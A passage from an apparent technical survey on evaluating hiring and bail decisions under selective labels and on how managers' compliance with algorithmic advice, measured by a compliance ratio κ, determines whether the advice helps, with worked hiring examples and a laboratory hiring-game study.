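*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al.) introduced a method called contraction, which starts with the most lenient decision-maker, who has the fewest missing outcomes. Suppose a second manager receives 1,000 applicants at random from the same pool as the second batch and hires 850 of them, of whom 450 succeed and 400 fail. An algorithm ranks those 850 and drops the bottom 250. That leaves 600 hires out of 1,000, as many as the first manager made, and the firm knows how all of them turned out. If fewer than 240 of them failed, the algorithm did better than the first manager.

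In this case the algorithm cannot rank the applicants because their recorded features are identical. It would have to drop 250 people at random, leaving about 282 failures among the 600, compared with 240 for the first manager. Sampling error aside, she must have learned something useful from her interviews that was not on the form.

Contraction can only make a lenient manager stricter. In the example, it can't evaluate a rule that would hire 900 people, or one that would hire any of the 150 whom the lenient manager rejected. An algorithm choosing freely from the whole pool may well pick some of those 150, so its true performance is uncertain. As Rambachan and colleagues point out, the method returns a single value even though a range of values is possible. The estimate can also be noisy if the most lenient manager handled few cases.

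Kleinberg and co-authors used near-random assignment of judges in a 2018 study of bail decisions. In one simulation, a machine-learning model that decided whom to jail could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, or reduce the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They checked their results under different assumptions about how often detained defendants would have missed court compared with released ones, which amounts to limiting the gap δ(x).

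These large effects suggest that judges were releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing lower-risk ones. But some of the apparent errors may have been deliberate. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "omitted payoffs" for things that matter to a decision-maker but aren't part of the outcome a model predicts. For example, a judge may release a parent for the children's sake, despite some risk to the public.

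#### Bounds from two managers

A firm can use the lenient manager's records without pretending to know what happened to the people she rejected. Because assignment was random, the two groups of 1,000 applicants should contain about the same number of people who would succeed if hired. Each manager's records limit that number:

| | First manager | Lenient manager |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 600 | 850 |
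| Hired and succeeded | 360 | 450 |
| Rejected | 400 | 150 |
| Fewest possible successes if all were hired | 360 | 450 |
| Most possible successes if all were hired | 760 | 600 |

The number of people who would succeed if hired must satisfy both sets of limits, so it is between 450 and 600. The first manager hired 360 of them, so between 90 and 240 of the 400 people she rejected would have succeeded. Hiring all 400 would have changed the total by between −220 and +80.

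With more managers, the bounds are the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* shows that these bounds are sharp. The method does not require the lenient manager to hire everyone whom the stricter one would hire, a condition that, as Imbens and Angrist warned, is unlikely to hold when two people judge applicants on several criteria.

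When many managers have handled only a few cases each, some of the lower limits will be too high by chance and some of the upper limits too low. Taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit picks out these errors and makes the range look narrower than it should.

A mild extra assumption can legitimately narrow the bounds. Suppose the firm believes that no interview could justify putting any of these applicants' chances of success below 20% or above 80%. Then between 30 and 120 of the 150 applicants the lenient manager rejected would have succeeded, instead of between 0 and 150. The whole pool would contain between 480 and 570 applicants who would succeed if hired, including between 120 and 210 of those the first manager rejected.

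The lenient manager's records can also be used to check the earlier assumptions. If 90 to 240 of the 400 applicants rejected by the first manager would succeed, their success rate is between 22.5% and 60%. The first manager's hires succeeded 60% of the time, so the rejected applicants' rate is 0 to 37.5 points lower. The assumed gap of 10 to 30 points lies within this range. Ignorable selection implies no gap, which is possible only if all 150 people whom the lenient manager rejected would have succeeded. That is hard to believe, because 47% of the people she hired failed.

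#### Getting a single number

To replace the range with one number, researchers need a further assumption about how the managers differ. Let Z be the assigned manager, and let S be 1 if a hired applicant succeeded and 0 otherwise. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* gives conditions under which

p(x) = Cov(D0 × S, Z | X = x) / Cov(D0, Z | X = x)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With only two managers, this is the difference in their successful hires divided by the difference in their total hires:

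(450 − 360) / (850 − 600) = 90 / 250 = 36%

A success rate of 36% among all 1,000 applicants would mean 360 successes. But the lenient manager found 450 applicants who succeeded, so the 36% figure is impossible and the assumption behind it must be false in this example.

The formula is exact only if applicants' prospects are unrelated to how much their chance of being hired depends on which manager they get. This would be true if the records contained everything that predicts success, or if the lenient manager raised everyone's chance of being hired by the same number of percentage points. In practice, a lenient manager is likely to differ from a strict one mainly in how she treats doubtful applicants. If so, her extra hires are worse than average, and the formula wrongly applies their success rate to everyone.

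The paper itself calls the assumption often implausible. The problem is visible in the numbers above, but it would not always be. If the formula had given 50%, which is well inside the bounds, the firm could not have told from these records whether that figure was right.

The bounds may be the better choice even when the assumption is true. The paper took 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, simulated ten loan officers, hid the outcomes of applications that the simulated officers refused, and trained models on the remaining data. Models trained using the bounds predicted repayment more accurately than those trained using the single-number formula, even in simulations designed to satisfy the formula's assumption. The paper suggests this may be because the formula divides one estimated quantity by another, which makes it unstable in ordinary samples.

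### Detecting errors without filling in the blanks

A firm can sometimes show that its decisions could be improved without estimating every missing outcome. But an outsider does not know what a manager knew about an applicant or what she was trying to achieve, so a choice that looks bad may have had a good reason. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which researchers can still identify systematic prediction mistakes in hiring, medical diagnosis and pretrial release, and derives a statistical test for them.

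To see how such a test is possible, suppose a manager hires anyone whose chance of success, given everything she knows, is above some cut-off. If her beliefs are accurate, the people she hires must succeed at a rate no lower than the cut-off, and the people she rejects would succeed at a rate no higher than it. The lenient manager's records show that at least 22.5% of the first manager's rejected applicants would have succeeded, so the first manager's cut-off must be at least 22.5%.

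Suppose that in another group of applicants, whose success is worth just as much to the firm, only 15% of the people she hired succeeded. Her cut-off for that group can't be above 15%. If she was applying the same cut-off to both groups, private information can't explain her decisions, and she must have misjudged at least one of the groups. This argument depends on the two groups being worth the same to her. If she accepted more risk in one of them because the firm urgently needed staff there, her decisions would no longer imply an error.

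A prediction mistake in this sense is a pattern of misjudgement, whereas a mistake as defined earlier is a single decision. A manager who used all her information perfectly would still hire some people who failed. Finding a pattern is encouraging for a firm that wants to introduce a tool, because the manager has evidently overlooked something in the records. But a manager who misreads application forms might also misread or ignore a recommendation based on them.

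Researchers can also compare two algorithms without any assumption about the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* tests whether an existing algorithm could be made more accurate for each of two groups without widening the gap between the shares of each group it selects. The method fills in every missing outcome so that the existing algorithm is correct. If an alternative still makes fewer errors, it would make fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes were. When the existing algorithm fails this test, the paper shows how to construct a single replacement that is certain to be more accurate for both groups.

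This standard is demanding because, leaving aside the two groups, a replacement can meet it for applicants with identical features only if the existing algorithm's recorded errors make up more than half of all cases. For example, a rule that would reject everyone in the second batch has 360 recorded errors per 1,000 applicants under the first manager and 450 under the lenient manager. Both are below 500, so neither set of records proves that hiring everyone would be more accurate. The records also don't prove that rejecting everyone would be more accurate, because they contain only 240 and 400 failures.

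### Replacing the manager and advising her

All of these methods are designed to evaluate human decisions or the decisions an algorithm would make on its own. If the tool only gives advice, the result also depends on which recommendations the manager follows, and none of the methods provides any information about that. For "hire" advice to everyone in the second batch, the difference is large:

| Assumption about the 400 rejected applicants | Number who would have succeeded | Change in the total if the firm hires all 400 | Change in the total if the manager may follow or ignore the advice |
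|---|---|---|---|
| Selection is ignorable | 240 | +80 | −160 to +240 |
| They succeed 10 to 30 points less often | 120 to 200 | −160 to 0 | −280 to +200 |
| Random assignment to a lenient manager | 90 to 240 | −220 to +80 | −310 to +240 |
| None | 0 to 400 | −400 to +400 | −400 to +400 |

The lowest figure in the last column is for a manager who takes on only the people who would fail, and the highest is for one who takes on only those who would succeed. Even if we assume ignorable selection, which fixes the number of successes at 240, we can't tell whether the advice would help.

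As with "do not hire" advice, a recommendation might help even if the manager would gain nothing by always following it. If the rejected applicants would succeed 10 to 30 points less often than those hired, hiring all of them could not raise the total, but advising the manager to hire them all might raise it by up to 200.

None of these assumptions narrows the range of −360 to +240 for "do not hire" advice, which never depended on the missing outcomes.

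Knowing the compliance rate as well would not determine the effect of "hire" advice either. Suppose the firm knew that 160 of the 400 rejected applicants would have succeeded, and that the manager would follow the advice for half of the 400. The change in the total could range from a fall of 200, if all 200 people she hired would fail, to a rise of 120, if they included all 160 who would succeed.

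## Assumptions about when people follow advice

Baseline data don't show which recommendations the manager would follow, so any conclusion about advice has to rest on an assumption about compliance.

### Following advice with a fixed probability

The simplest assumption is that the manager follows every recommendation with the same probability, whatever she thinks of the applicant. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, call this probability the adherence level, θ. With probability θ the person does what the algorithm recommends, and otherwise she does what she would have done without it. For a one-off decision this gives

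Gain from advice = θ × gain if she always followed it

In the second batch, always following "do not hire" advice would lower the total by 120, so a manager who follows it half the time lowers it by 60. A different θ changes the size of the loss but can't turn it into a gain, so the best advice is the same for a manager who follows one recommendation in ten as for one who follows nine in ten. A firm that assumes uniform adherence could choose its advice without measuring how often managers follow it.

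This works only if each decision has no effect on later ones. In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, the algorithm's advice leads the decision-maker to a situation she doesn't know how to handle, such as one involving a newly introduced treatment. The advice is the best possible if she also follows the next recommendation, but on her own she chooses badly there. With their illustrative numbers, the advice does worse than no advice unless she follows it more than 95% of the time. They propose computing the advice for the θ one expects. They also prove that, if θ is known only to lie in some range, planning for the lowest value gives the best worst-case result.

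They also consider an adversary who sets the probability of compliance separately for every situation, but never below θ. They prove that against the best advice for that θ, the adversary can do no more damage than by setting the probability to θ everywhere. This looks surprising next to the hiring example, where a manager who followed "do not hire" advice half the time in the second batch could change the total by anything from −300 to +180.

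The two results differ because the person knows different things in each. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, the algorithm has all the information that the person has. The hiring manager has also interviewed the applicants, so she can respond differently to two people with identical forms, one who would succeed and one who would fail. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave such cases to future work.

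Other models let compliance vary, but only with recorded information. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, let the probability of following advice differ for each situation and each piece of advice, and also let the algorithm give no advice. In *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), whose examples include thermostat settings and assisted driving, the person's action depends on the recommendation and the recorded context. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, assume that the decision-maker either adopts the advice for everyone with the same features or ignores it for all of them.

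Even this much variation can reverse the effect of advice. Suppose the 100 hires the tool advised against in the first batch were 50 career changers, of whom 45 were bad, and 50 recent graduates, of whom 15 were bad. If the manager followed the advice only for the graduates, she would avoid 15 bad hires and lose 35 good ones, and her total would fall by 20. It would have risen by 20 if she had followed the advice for all 100.

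In a study of fairness, Ge and colleagues ask which advice can never widen the gap between two groups' chances of getting a "yes" they deserve, whatever the pattern of compliance. For every type of applicant, the advice must be no harsher on the disadvantaged group than the human already is, and no more generous to the advantaged group. The advice's own gap must also be no wider than the human's. If the human's decisions have no gap, the only advice that qualifies is to make those same decisions. A guarantee that covers every pattern of compliance therefore allows very little advice, so a useful guarantee has to rule some patterns out.

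### When compliance is no worse than random

McLaughlin and Spiess rule out patterns in which the manager tends to follow advice in the wrong cases. The version of McLaughlin and Spiess's paper dated November 2026 states the condition in terms of the gain from reversing an unassisted decision:

M = Y(1 − D0) − Y(D0)

M is +1 if the decision was a mistake, meaning that the applicant was hired and failed or was rejected but would have succeeded, and −1 otherwise. m1(x) is the average of M among hired applicants with features x, and m0(x) is the average among rejected applicants with those features. In the second batch, 240 of the 600 hires failed and 360 succeeded, so m1 is (240 − 360)/600 = −0.2.

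The result requires monotonicity and three further assumptions. Among people with the same features and the same unassisted decision, compliance must not be negatively related to the gain from reversal:

Cov(C, M | D0, X) ≥ 0

The manager must also follow the advice at least some of the time, so that P(C = 1 | D0, X) ≥ ε for some ε above zero. Finally, the decisions she still makes for herself must on average be no worse than her unassisted ones:

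E[Y(A) − Y(D0) | C = 0 or no advice] ≥ 0

Under these assumptions, advice is certain to help wherever reversing the decision-maker's decisions would help on average. The proof first sets aside the cases in which the tool gives no advice or she ignores it. By the last assumption, these cases add zero or more to the gain, so leaving them out still gives a lower bound on it.

In the remaining cases, advice has an effect only when it contradicts her unassisted decision, D0, and it then changes the outcome by M. The total gain is therefore at least the sum of C × M over all applicants for whom the advice contradicts D0.

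Now take the hires with features x whom the tool advises against. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

E[C × M] = P(C = 1) × m1(x) + Cov(C, M)

where every term refers to those hires. The covariance is not negative, and P(C = 1) is at least ε. If m1(x) is positive, the average gain per hire is therefore at least ε × m1(x), which is also positive. The same argument with m0(x) covers "hire" advice to people she rejected.

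No higher floor is possible, because the assumptions allow her to follow the advice at random with probability ε and otherwise decide as before, which makes the gain exactly ε × m1(x). If m1(x) is negative, in the worst case she always follows the advice, which changes the outcome by m1(x) per hire.

For the 100 hires in the first batch, treated as one group, m1 is (60 − 40)/100 = +0.2. If the manager follows the advice at least 30% of the time, the advice raises her total by at least 6. Without the assumption about compliance, the change in her total could be anywhere from −40 to +60. In the second batch, the worst case for "do not hire" advice improves from −360 to −120, but the firm still can't rule out a loss.

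#### The triage rule

For each set of features, McLaughlin and Spiess's recommendation rule compares how much the total would change if the manager always followed "hire" advice with how much it would change if she always followed "do not hire" advice. The rule gives the advice with the larger gain, or no advice if neither has a gain. They prove that this is a maximin rule, meaning that its worst possible result is at least as good as that of any other available rule.

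The triage rule, which earlier researchers proposed for dividing cases between people and machines, gives the machine a type of case only if its decisions would be better than the human's on average. McLaughlin and Spiess arrive at the same rule for a machine that only advises, because the worst case they allow is that people follow its advice at random. Random compliance shrinks the effect of always following the advice but doesn't change its direction, so advice is safe exactly where the recommended action would be better than the human's decision on average.

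Uniform adherence therefore leads to the same advice as this much weaker assumption. If adherence is uniform, the firm can treat +6 as a forecast of what advice to the 100 would achieve at 30% compliance, but under the weaker assumption +6 is only the least the advice could achieve.

### The compliance ratio

A firm may believe that its manager is better than random at choosing which advice to follow, or fear that she is worse. For outcomes that are simply good or bad, McLaughlin and Spiess express this with a single number, κ. They assume that, among decisions of the same kind that receive the same recommendation,

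compliance rate where she was wrong ≥ κ × compliance rate where she was right

To see what this implies, let q be the share of her hires in some group that were mistakes. Let k1 be her compliance rate on those mistakes and k0 her rate on the hires that were right. A bad hire costs cB, and losing a good applicant costs cG. "Do not hire" advice then changes the outcome per hire by

k1 × q × cB − k0 × (1 − q) × cG

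Since k1 is at least κ × k0, this can't be negative if κ × q × cB is at least (1 − q) × cG. Rearranging gives the threshold for "do not hire" advice, and the same steps with the costs exchanged give the threshold for "hire" advice:

| Advice | Give it only if the share of mistakes is at least |
|---|---|
| Do not hire | cG / (cG + κ × cB), among the people she hired |
| Hire | cB / (κ × cG + cB), among the people she rejected |

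If a group passes both tests, the firm gives the advice with the larger guaranteed gain, and if it passes neither, the firm gives no advice. The thresholds depend heavily on the costs of hiring errors. For example, if a bad hire costs three times as much as a missed good one and κ is 1, the thresholds are 25% for "do not hire" advice and 75% for "hire" advice.

In the hiring example both costs are 1, so both thresholds are 1/(1 + κ). Equivalently, advice can't lower the total if κ is at least its break-even value, the number of right decisions divided by the number of mistakes.

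A κ of 0 places no restriction on how the manager chooses, and the threshold is 100%, so the firm should advise against her decisions only where all of them were mistakes. At a κ of 1, she is at least as likely to follow advice when she was wrong as when she was right, and the threshold is 50%, as in the triage rule. Values above 1 mean that she can partly tell her mistakes from her good decisions once she sees the advice. At a κ of 3, only a quarter of her decisions need to have been mistakes. The firm can then give advice that would do harm if she always followed it, because it assumes she will ignore most of the bad recommendations.

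The second batch is an example. Of the 600 hires, 360 were right and 240 were mistakes, so "do not hire" advice can't lower the total if κ is at least 360/240 = 1.5. Suppose she follows the advice for 60% of her mistakes and 20% of her good hires, so κ is 3. She drops 144 people who would have failed and 72 who would have succeeded, and the total rises by 72. She follows the advice for 216 of the 600 hires, or 36%. If she had followed it for 36% of her mistakes and 36% of her good hires, the total would have fallen by about 43.

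The gain is +72 if her other decisions stay the same. If having the tool led her to make 72 more mistakes in the decisions she still makes herself, perhaps because she interviewed less carefully, the gain would disappear.

Once κ is above the break-even value, the minimum compliance rate determines how large the guaranteed gain is. If she follows the advice for at least a share ε of her mistakes, the total rises by at least

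ε × (number of mistakes − number of right decisions / κ)

With ε at 30% and κ at 3, that is 0.3 × (240 − 120) = 36. The paper's proof assumes that ε is no larger than κ. If ε is larger, the published thresholds are more conservative than necessary. Compliance can't exceed 100% on the decisions that were right, so a compliance rate of at least 50% on the mistakes implies a ratio of at least 0.5.

The ratio counts mistakes without regard to their size, which is why the more general theorem uses a covariance. Suppose a firm measures profit and the tool advises against ten hires. Five of them lose the firm 1 each, one loses it 50, and four earn it 5 each. Dropping all ten would raise profit by 35. If the manager drops the five small losses and three of the profitable hires, she has followed the advice on 83% of her mistakes and 75% of her good decisions. The ratio is above 1, but profit falls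 by 10 because she kept the hire that loses 50. A firm that measures profit needs the covariance condition, which this manager violates.

### Adding the outcomes that are missing

Both versions of the theorem assume that the designer knows all the potential outcomes, including how rejected applicants would have done. McLaughlin and Spiess list selective labels among the practical obstacles to learning from baseline data, but their theorems for baseline data do not address this problem because they assume complete outcomes.

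The break-even value of 1.5 for "do not hire" advice is unaffected, because the files contain every outcome it depends on. The break-even value for "hire" advice depends on the share of rejected applicants who would have succeeded, and the firm has at best a range for that share.

The two problems can be combined in a few lines. The derivation is worked out here and does not appear in McLaughlin and Spiess's paper. Let q now be the share of rejected applicants who would have succeeded. For given compliance rates, "hire" advice changes the outcome per rejected applicant by

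k1 × q × cG − k0 × (1 − q) × cB

This rises with q, because a larger q means more mistakes to correct and fewer good decisions to spoil. The worst case is therefore at the lowest q that the outcome assumptions allow. If that q passes the threshold for "hire" advice, the advice can't do harm at any q in the range. Otherwise, some combination of outcomes and compliance consistent with the firm's assumptions produces a loss.

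If 30% to 50% of the 400 rejected applicants in the second batch would have succeeded, the firm has to plan for 30%, which means 120 mistakes and 280 correct rejections. The break-even value is then 280/120, or about 2.33. If the manager follows the advice on 60% of the mistakes and 20% of the correct rejections, she would hire 72 people who succeed and 56 who fail, for a gain of 16. At 50%, there would be 200 mistakes, and she would hire 120 people who succeed and 40 who fail, for a gain of 80. Her gain from "hire" advice is therefore between 16 and 80, compared with 72 from "do not hire" advice.

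The break-even value is very sensitive to the assumption about outcomes:

| Assumption about the 400 rejected applicants | Fewest who would have succeeded | κ needed to rule out a loss from "hire" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Selection is ignorable | 240 | 0.67 |
| They succeed 10 to 30 points less often | 120 | 2.33 |
| Random assignment to a lenient manager | 90 | 3.44 |
| None | 0 | no value is enough |

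In the last row, the rejections may all have been correct. If so, even a manager with perfect judgement about advice would have no mistakes to correct. A very large κ would limit the possible loss without proving a gain.

The doctor in the earlier example has this problem with both kinds of advice, because the lowest possible share of mistakes is zero among both treated and untreated patients. Without an assumption about the missing outcomes, neither kind passes at any κ.

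### Whether κ can be justified in advance

The usual argument for a κ above 1 is that when people are unsure, they make more mistakes and listen more to advice. McLaughlin and Spiess justify their assumption this way. Research on advice-taking supports the claim that people listen more when unsure. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reviews this research and reports that how far people discount advice depends on their uncertainty, their prior knowledge, the stakes, and how expert they think the adviser is.

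But uncertainty alone may not produce a large enough κ. Suppose the manager felt confident about half of her 600 hires and doubtful about the rest, and she was right to: 70% of the first half succeeded and 50% of the second. If she follows "do not hire" advice only for the doubtful half, she rejects 150 people who would have failed and 150 who would have succeeded. She then follows the advice on 62.5% of her mistaken hires and 41.7% of her correct ones. The ratio is 1.5, which is above 1, but her total number of correct decisions does not change.

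The ratio equals the break-even value because a manager who hires only people with at least an even chance of success, given everything she knows, cannot expect to gain by dropping any group of hires she picks out using the same knowledge. On average, at least half of any such group will succeed. For κ to exceed 1.5, the recommendation has to give her new information or make her use information she had overlooked. That could happen if she had never noticed how people with this work history tend to turn out. It is much less likely if she had already read the form carefully and taken it into account. A firm that assumes a κ above the break-even value is therefore assuming that its advice is informative to this manager, which is close to what it set out to discover.

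There are also reasons to expect a low κ. If the manager hired some applicants because she got along with them, those hires may be both the most likely to be mistakes and the ones she is least willing to give up. Conflicting aims can also lower κ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe research on Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box for each order. Some workers used private information to improve on the recommendations, fitting orders into smaller boxes because they could see that items would fold or compress. The researchers suspected that others had a different goal and chose larger boxes to save themselves effort.

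People may also be poor judges of when advice is better than their own opinion. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) cites research in which people combined their own forecast with an algorithm's, but the weight they gave the algorithm depended only weakly on which forecast was more informative. In the paper's own experiment, participants chose pension portfolios after receiving AI recommendations. On several dimensions, 28% to 40% of the difference between recommendations carried over into the final portfolios, but differences in the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, did not detectably carry over. Such partial compliance is common and is not evidence that people are picking out the better advice.

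The right value of κ may differ even within one firm. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants could override a forecasting tool. Their overrides lowered profits on average, but raised them on products whose sales were growing. The tool had less sales history for those products, so the merchants probably had more information about them than the tool did. A single κ for all products would have hidden the difference between growing and declining products.

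None of these arguments gives a numerical estimate. Ge and colleagues point out that nobody can learn the pattern of compliance until an algorithm is already in use, "potentially with poor consequences". Chen and colleagues' learning algorithm must also be in use first, because it starts from the assumption that the person will follow every piece of advice and lowers its estimates as she rejects some. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, sort responses to advice into classes much like McLaughlin and Spiess's, but they use randomised experiments to estimate the effect among people who comply.

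Laboratory studies can measure κ if they record a decision before showing the advice. As *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, neither the share of decisions that match the advice nor the share that people change shows whether they relied on it in the right cases. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use two more informative measures. One is how often people switch when they were wrong and the advice was right. The other is how often they stand firm when they were right and the advice was wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, these give the ratio directly:

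κ = switching rate when first wrong / (1 − rate of standing firm when first right)

Someone who switches in 60% of the first kind of case and 20% of the second has a ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The calculation excludes cases where the first decision already agreed with the advice. A ratio measured this way is the best available starting point for a firm with only baseline data, but it comes from other people using another tool, and writing down a first answer may make people more reluctant to change it.

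### Reporting results for a range of values

Since the baseline data can't favour one κ over another, a firm should show how its conclusion depends on κ. In the second batch, the lowest possible changes in the total are as follows, with 30% to 50% of rejected applicants assumed to be potential successes and no minimum compliance rate:

| κ | Lowest change with "do not hire" advice | Lowest change with "hire" advice |
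|---|---|---|
| 0 | −360 | −280 |
| 0.5 | −240 | −220 |
| 1 | −120 | −160 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −67 |
| 2 | 0 | −20 |
| 2.33 or more | 0 | 0 |

The highest possible changes are +240 and +200 in every row, because κ is only a minimum and the manager might follow the advice in exactly the right cases. Raising κ therefore only rules out bad results. The zeros become gains if the firm can also assume a minimum compliance rate. If the manager follows the advice in at least 30% of the cases she would otherwise get wrong, the figures at a κ of 3 are +36 and +8.

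The break-even value is usually the most useful single figure to report, for the same reason that the breakdown level is for assumptions about outcomes. For "hire" advice, the firm should report it under several assumptions about the rejected applicants, because the κ of 2.33 depends on the assumed 30% success rate. The two compliance rates are also worth reporting. Rates of 60% and 20% have the same ratio as rates of 6% and 2%, but the gain from "do not hire" advice is +72 with the first pair and about +7 with the second.

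The firm's original tool does much better on this test. Of the 100 hires it advised against in the first batch, 60 were mistakes, so the break-even value is 40/60, or 0.67. It also advised hiring 150 people the manager had rejected. She hired another 150 applicants the tool recommended, and 130 of them (87%) succeeded. If the rejected applicants would have succeeded 10 to 30 percentage points less often, 85 to 115 of them were missed opportunities. With the lower figure, the break-even value is 65/85, or 0.76.

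Neither kind of advice can then lower her total of 160 as long as κ is at least 0.76, so the firm need not assume that she can tell good advice from bad. If she complied 60% of the time on mistakes and 20% of the time elsewhere, her total would rise by 66 to 90. If κ is 1, the "hire" advice cannot lower her total unless the gap between hired and rejected applicants exceeds about 37 points, at which fewer than half of the rejected applicants would have succeeded.

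McLaughlin and Spiess varied κ in the same way using the unassisted decisions from their hiring game, and the recommended rule changed several times as κ rose. They concluded that they could not have determined from the baseline data which of those rules would work best.

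## Laboratory tests of forecasts made from unassisted decisions

A laboratory experiment can provide two things that a firm's files lack: the right decision in every case, including the cases that people rejected, and decisions made with advice. Researchers can show advice to some people and withhold it from others, use the unassisted group's decisions to forecast those of the advised groups, and compare the forecast with what the advised groups did. If a forecasting method fails under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it when half the outcomes are missing.

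### The hiring game

McLaughlin and Spiess recruited people online and asked each to hire or reject 25 invented applicants. Of the 1,675 people who began, about 35% failed a comprehension question and had to stop, and 1,083 finished. They received $2.04, plus $2 if one randomly chosen decision was correct. Nobody told them which of their decisions were correct, so they could not learn from experience how good the advice was.

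Each applicant had a role, which only the subject saw, and a personality type from A to E, which only the algorithm saw. Subjects could consult a chart of how role and type together determined whether an applicant was good. The shares and advice rules in the paper imply this layout:

| Role | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering (2 of each type) | good | good | good | good | good |
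| Sales (2 of each type) | bad | good | good | good | bad |
| Communications (1 of each type) | bad | bad | bad | good | good |

A person who knew only the role would do best by hiring everyone in engineering and sales, and an algorithm given only the type would do best by rejecting type A and hiring the rest. Each would be right 76% of the time.

Subjects without advice made the right decision 69.5% of the time. Their choices looked like probability matching, which here means hiring applicants for each role about as often as applicants for that role were good. This is a poor strategy when the aim is to make as many right decisions as possible. If 60% of sales applicants are good, hiring a random 60% of them is right in 52% of cases, while hiring all of them is right in 60%.

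About 120 subjects were in this control group and about 240 in each of the four groups that saw advice:

| Advice | A | B | C | D | E | Score if always followed | Subjects' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | reject | hire | hire | hire | hire | 76% | 76.2% |
| Triage | reject | – | – | hire | hire | 75% | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | reject | – | – | hire | reject | 71% | 80.1% |
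| Complementary | reject | hire | hire | hire | reject | 72% | 81.6% |

The "always followed" column uses the control group's accuracy for cases where the algorithm gave no advice. The four kinds of advice differ in what their designers assumed about people. Predictive advice is the best an algorithm can do if people follow it. Triage advice is designed for people who follow any advice they get and otherwise make good use of what they know. The two complementary versions are designed for people who hire every engineer whatever the algorithm recommends, so they are tuned only to the other applicants.

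Of the four kinds of advice, the one that would have scored best by itself led to the worst results, and the two that would have scored lowest led to the best. The top two did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but subjects given any advice except the predictive kind did significantly better than both unassisted subjects and the algorithm alone.

#### Where subjects overrode the advice

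In a yes-or-no decision, every departure from the advice either corrects an error or creates one. Subjects with complementary advice went against it in 25.6% of decisions and scored 9.6 points more than they would have by always following it. So departures from wrong advice must have made up 17.6% of all decisions, and departures from right advice 8.0%. The complementary advice was wrong for 28% of applicants, so subjects overrode 63% of the wrong recommendations and only 11% of the right ones. The same calculation for predictive advice gives 41% and 13%.

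The difference comes from which applicants each algorithm got wrong. The complementary advice was wrong about seven of the 25 applicants, but four of those were engineers, whom subjects knew to be good, so subjects could catch those errors. The predictive advice was wrong about six, but only two of those were engineers. The other four were sales and communications applicants, about whom subjects had no strong view.

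Subjects needed some understanding of the tool to catch them. Of the 961 subjects who received advice, 376 answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly. These 376 did as well as the others with predictive advice, but they gained no more from the other three kinds of advice than from predictive advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess do not report a compliance ratio, κ, for these groups, but one can be calculated from their figures by assuming that advice only ever moved decisions towards the recommendation and that subjects otherwise decided as the control group did. Complementary advice differed from 46.6% of the control group's decisions, made up of 24.4 points that were mistakes and 22.2 points that were correct. Subjects who saw the advice still went against it in 25.6% of decisions, so they must have switched in 21.0%. Accuracy rose by 12.1 points, so about 16.5 points of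 the switches corrected mistakes and 4.5 points turned correct decisions into mistakes. Subjects therefore complied about 68% of the time when they would otherwise have been wrong and 20% of the time when they would have been right, a ratio of about 3.4. For predictive advice, the rates are about 58% and 40%, and the ratio is about 1.45.

Both groups came from the same pool of people, did the same task, and received randomly assigned advice. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the advice as well as on the people. A firm that uses a value of κ from a laboratory study should check whether its managers can recognise its own tool's errors as easily as the study's participants could recognise errors in the advice they saw.

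### What the control group could have predicted

Suppose McLaughlin and Spiess had run only the control group. They would have known how often unassisted subjects hired each type of applicant and how often they were wrong. Since both kinds of error cost the same, the break-even κ for each piece of advice is again the number of right decisions it would contradict divided by the number of mistakes:

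| Type | Share hired | Mistakes among those rejected | Mistakes among those hired | κ needed for "hire" | κ needed for "do not hire" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 6% | 43% | 15.7 | 1.33 |
| B | 68% | 52% | 7% | 0.92 | 13.3 |
| C | 65% | 58% | 8% | 0.72 | 11.5 |
| D | 68% | 100% | 0% | 0 | no value is enough |
| E | 67% | 53% | 36% | 0.89 | 1.78 |

A designer who assumes nothing about selective compliance can safely give only one piece of advice, to hire type D applicants. Every type D applicant is good, so this advice cannot turn a right decision into a wrong one. As the assumed κ rises, the rule adds "hire" for type C at 0.72, type E at 0.89 and type B at 0.92. At 1.33 it adds "do not hire" for type A, which makes it identical to the predictive advice.

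For type E, both "hire" and "do not hire" pass the test when κ is above 1.78, and the rule picks whichever has the larger guaranteed gain. "Hire" has the larger gain until κ reaches about 4.1. Beyond that, "do not hire" does, which results in the complementary advice. The switch happens because subjects hired twice as many type E applicants as they rejected, and so made more mistakes in total among the hires.

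The designer's choice between the advice that scored 76.2% and the advice that scored 81.6% would therefore have depended on whether κ was above 4.1, which the control data cannot show. Even using the ratio of 3.4 implied by the complementary group's behaviour, the designer would have chosen the predictive advice.

The forecasts look no better as ranges. The next table assumes, as before, that advice moves decisions only towards the recommendation and that subjects otherwise decide as the control group did:

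| Advice | Possible scores, any pattern of compliance | Lowest possible score at κ = 1 | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 53% to 93% | 68% | 76.2% |
| Triage | 59% to 85% | 68% | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | 53% to 86% | 64% | 80.1% |
| Complementary | 47% to 94% | 64% | 81.6% |

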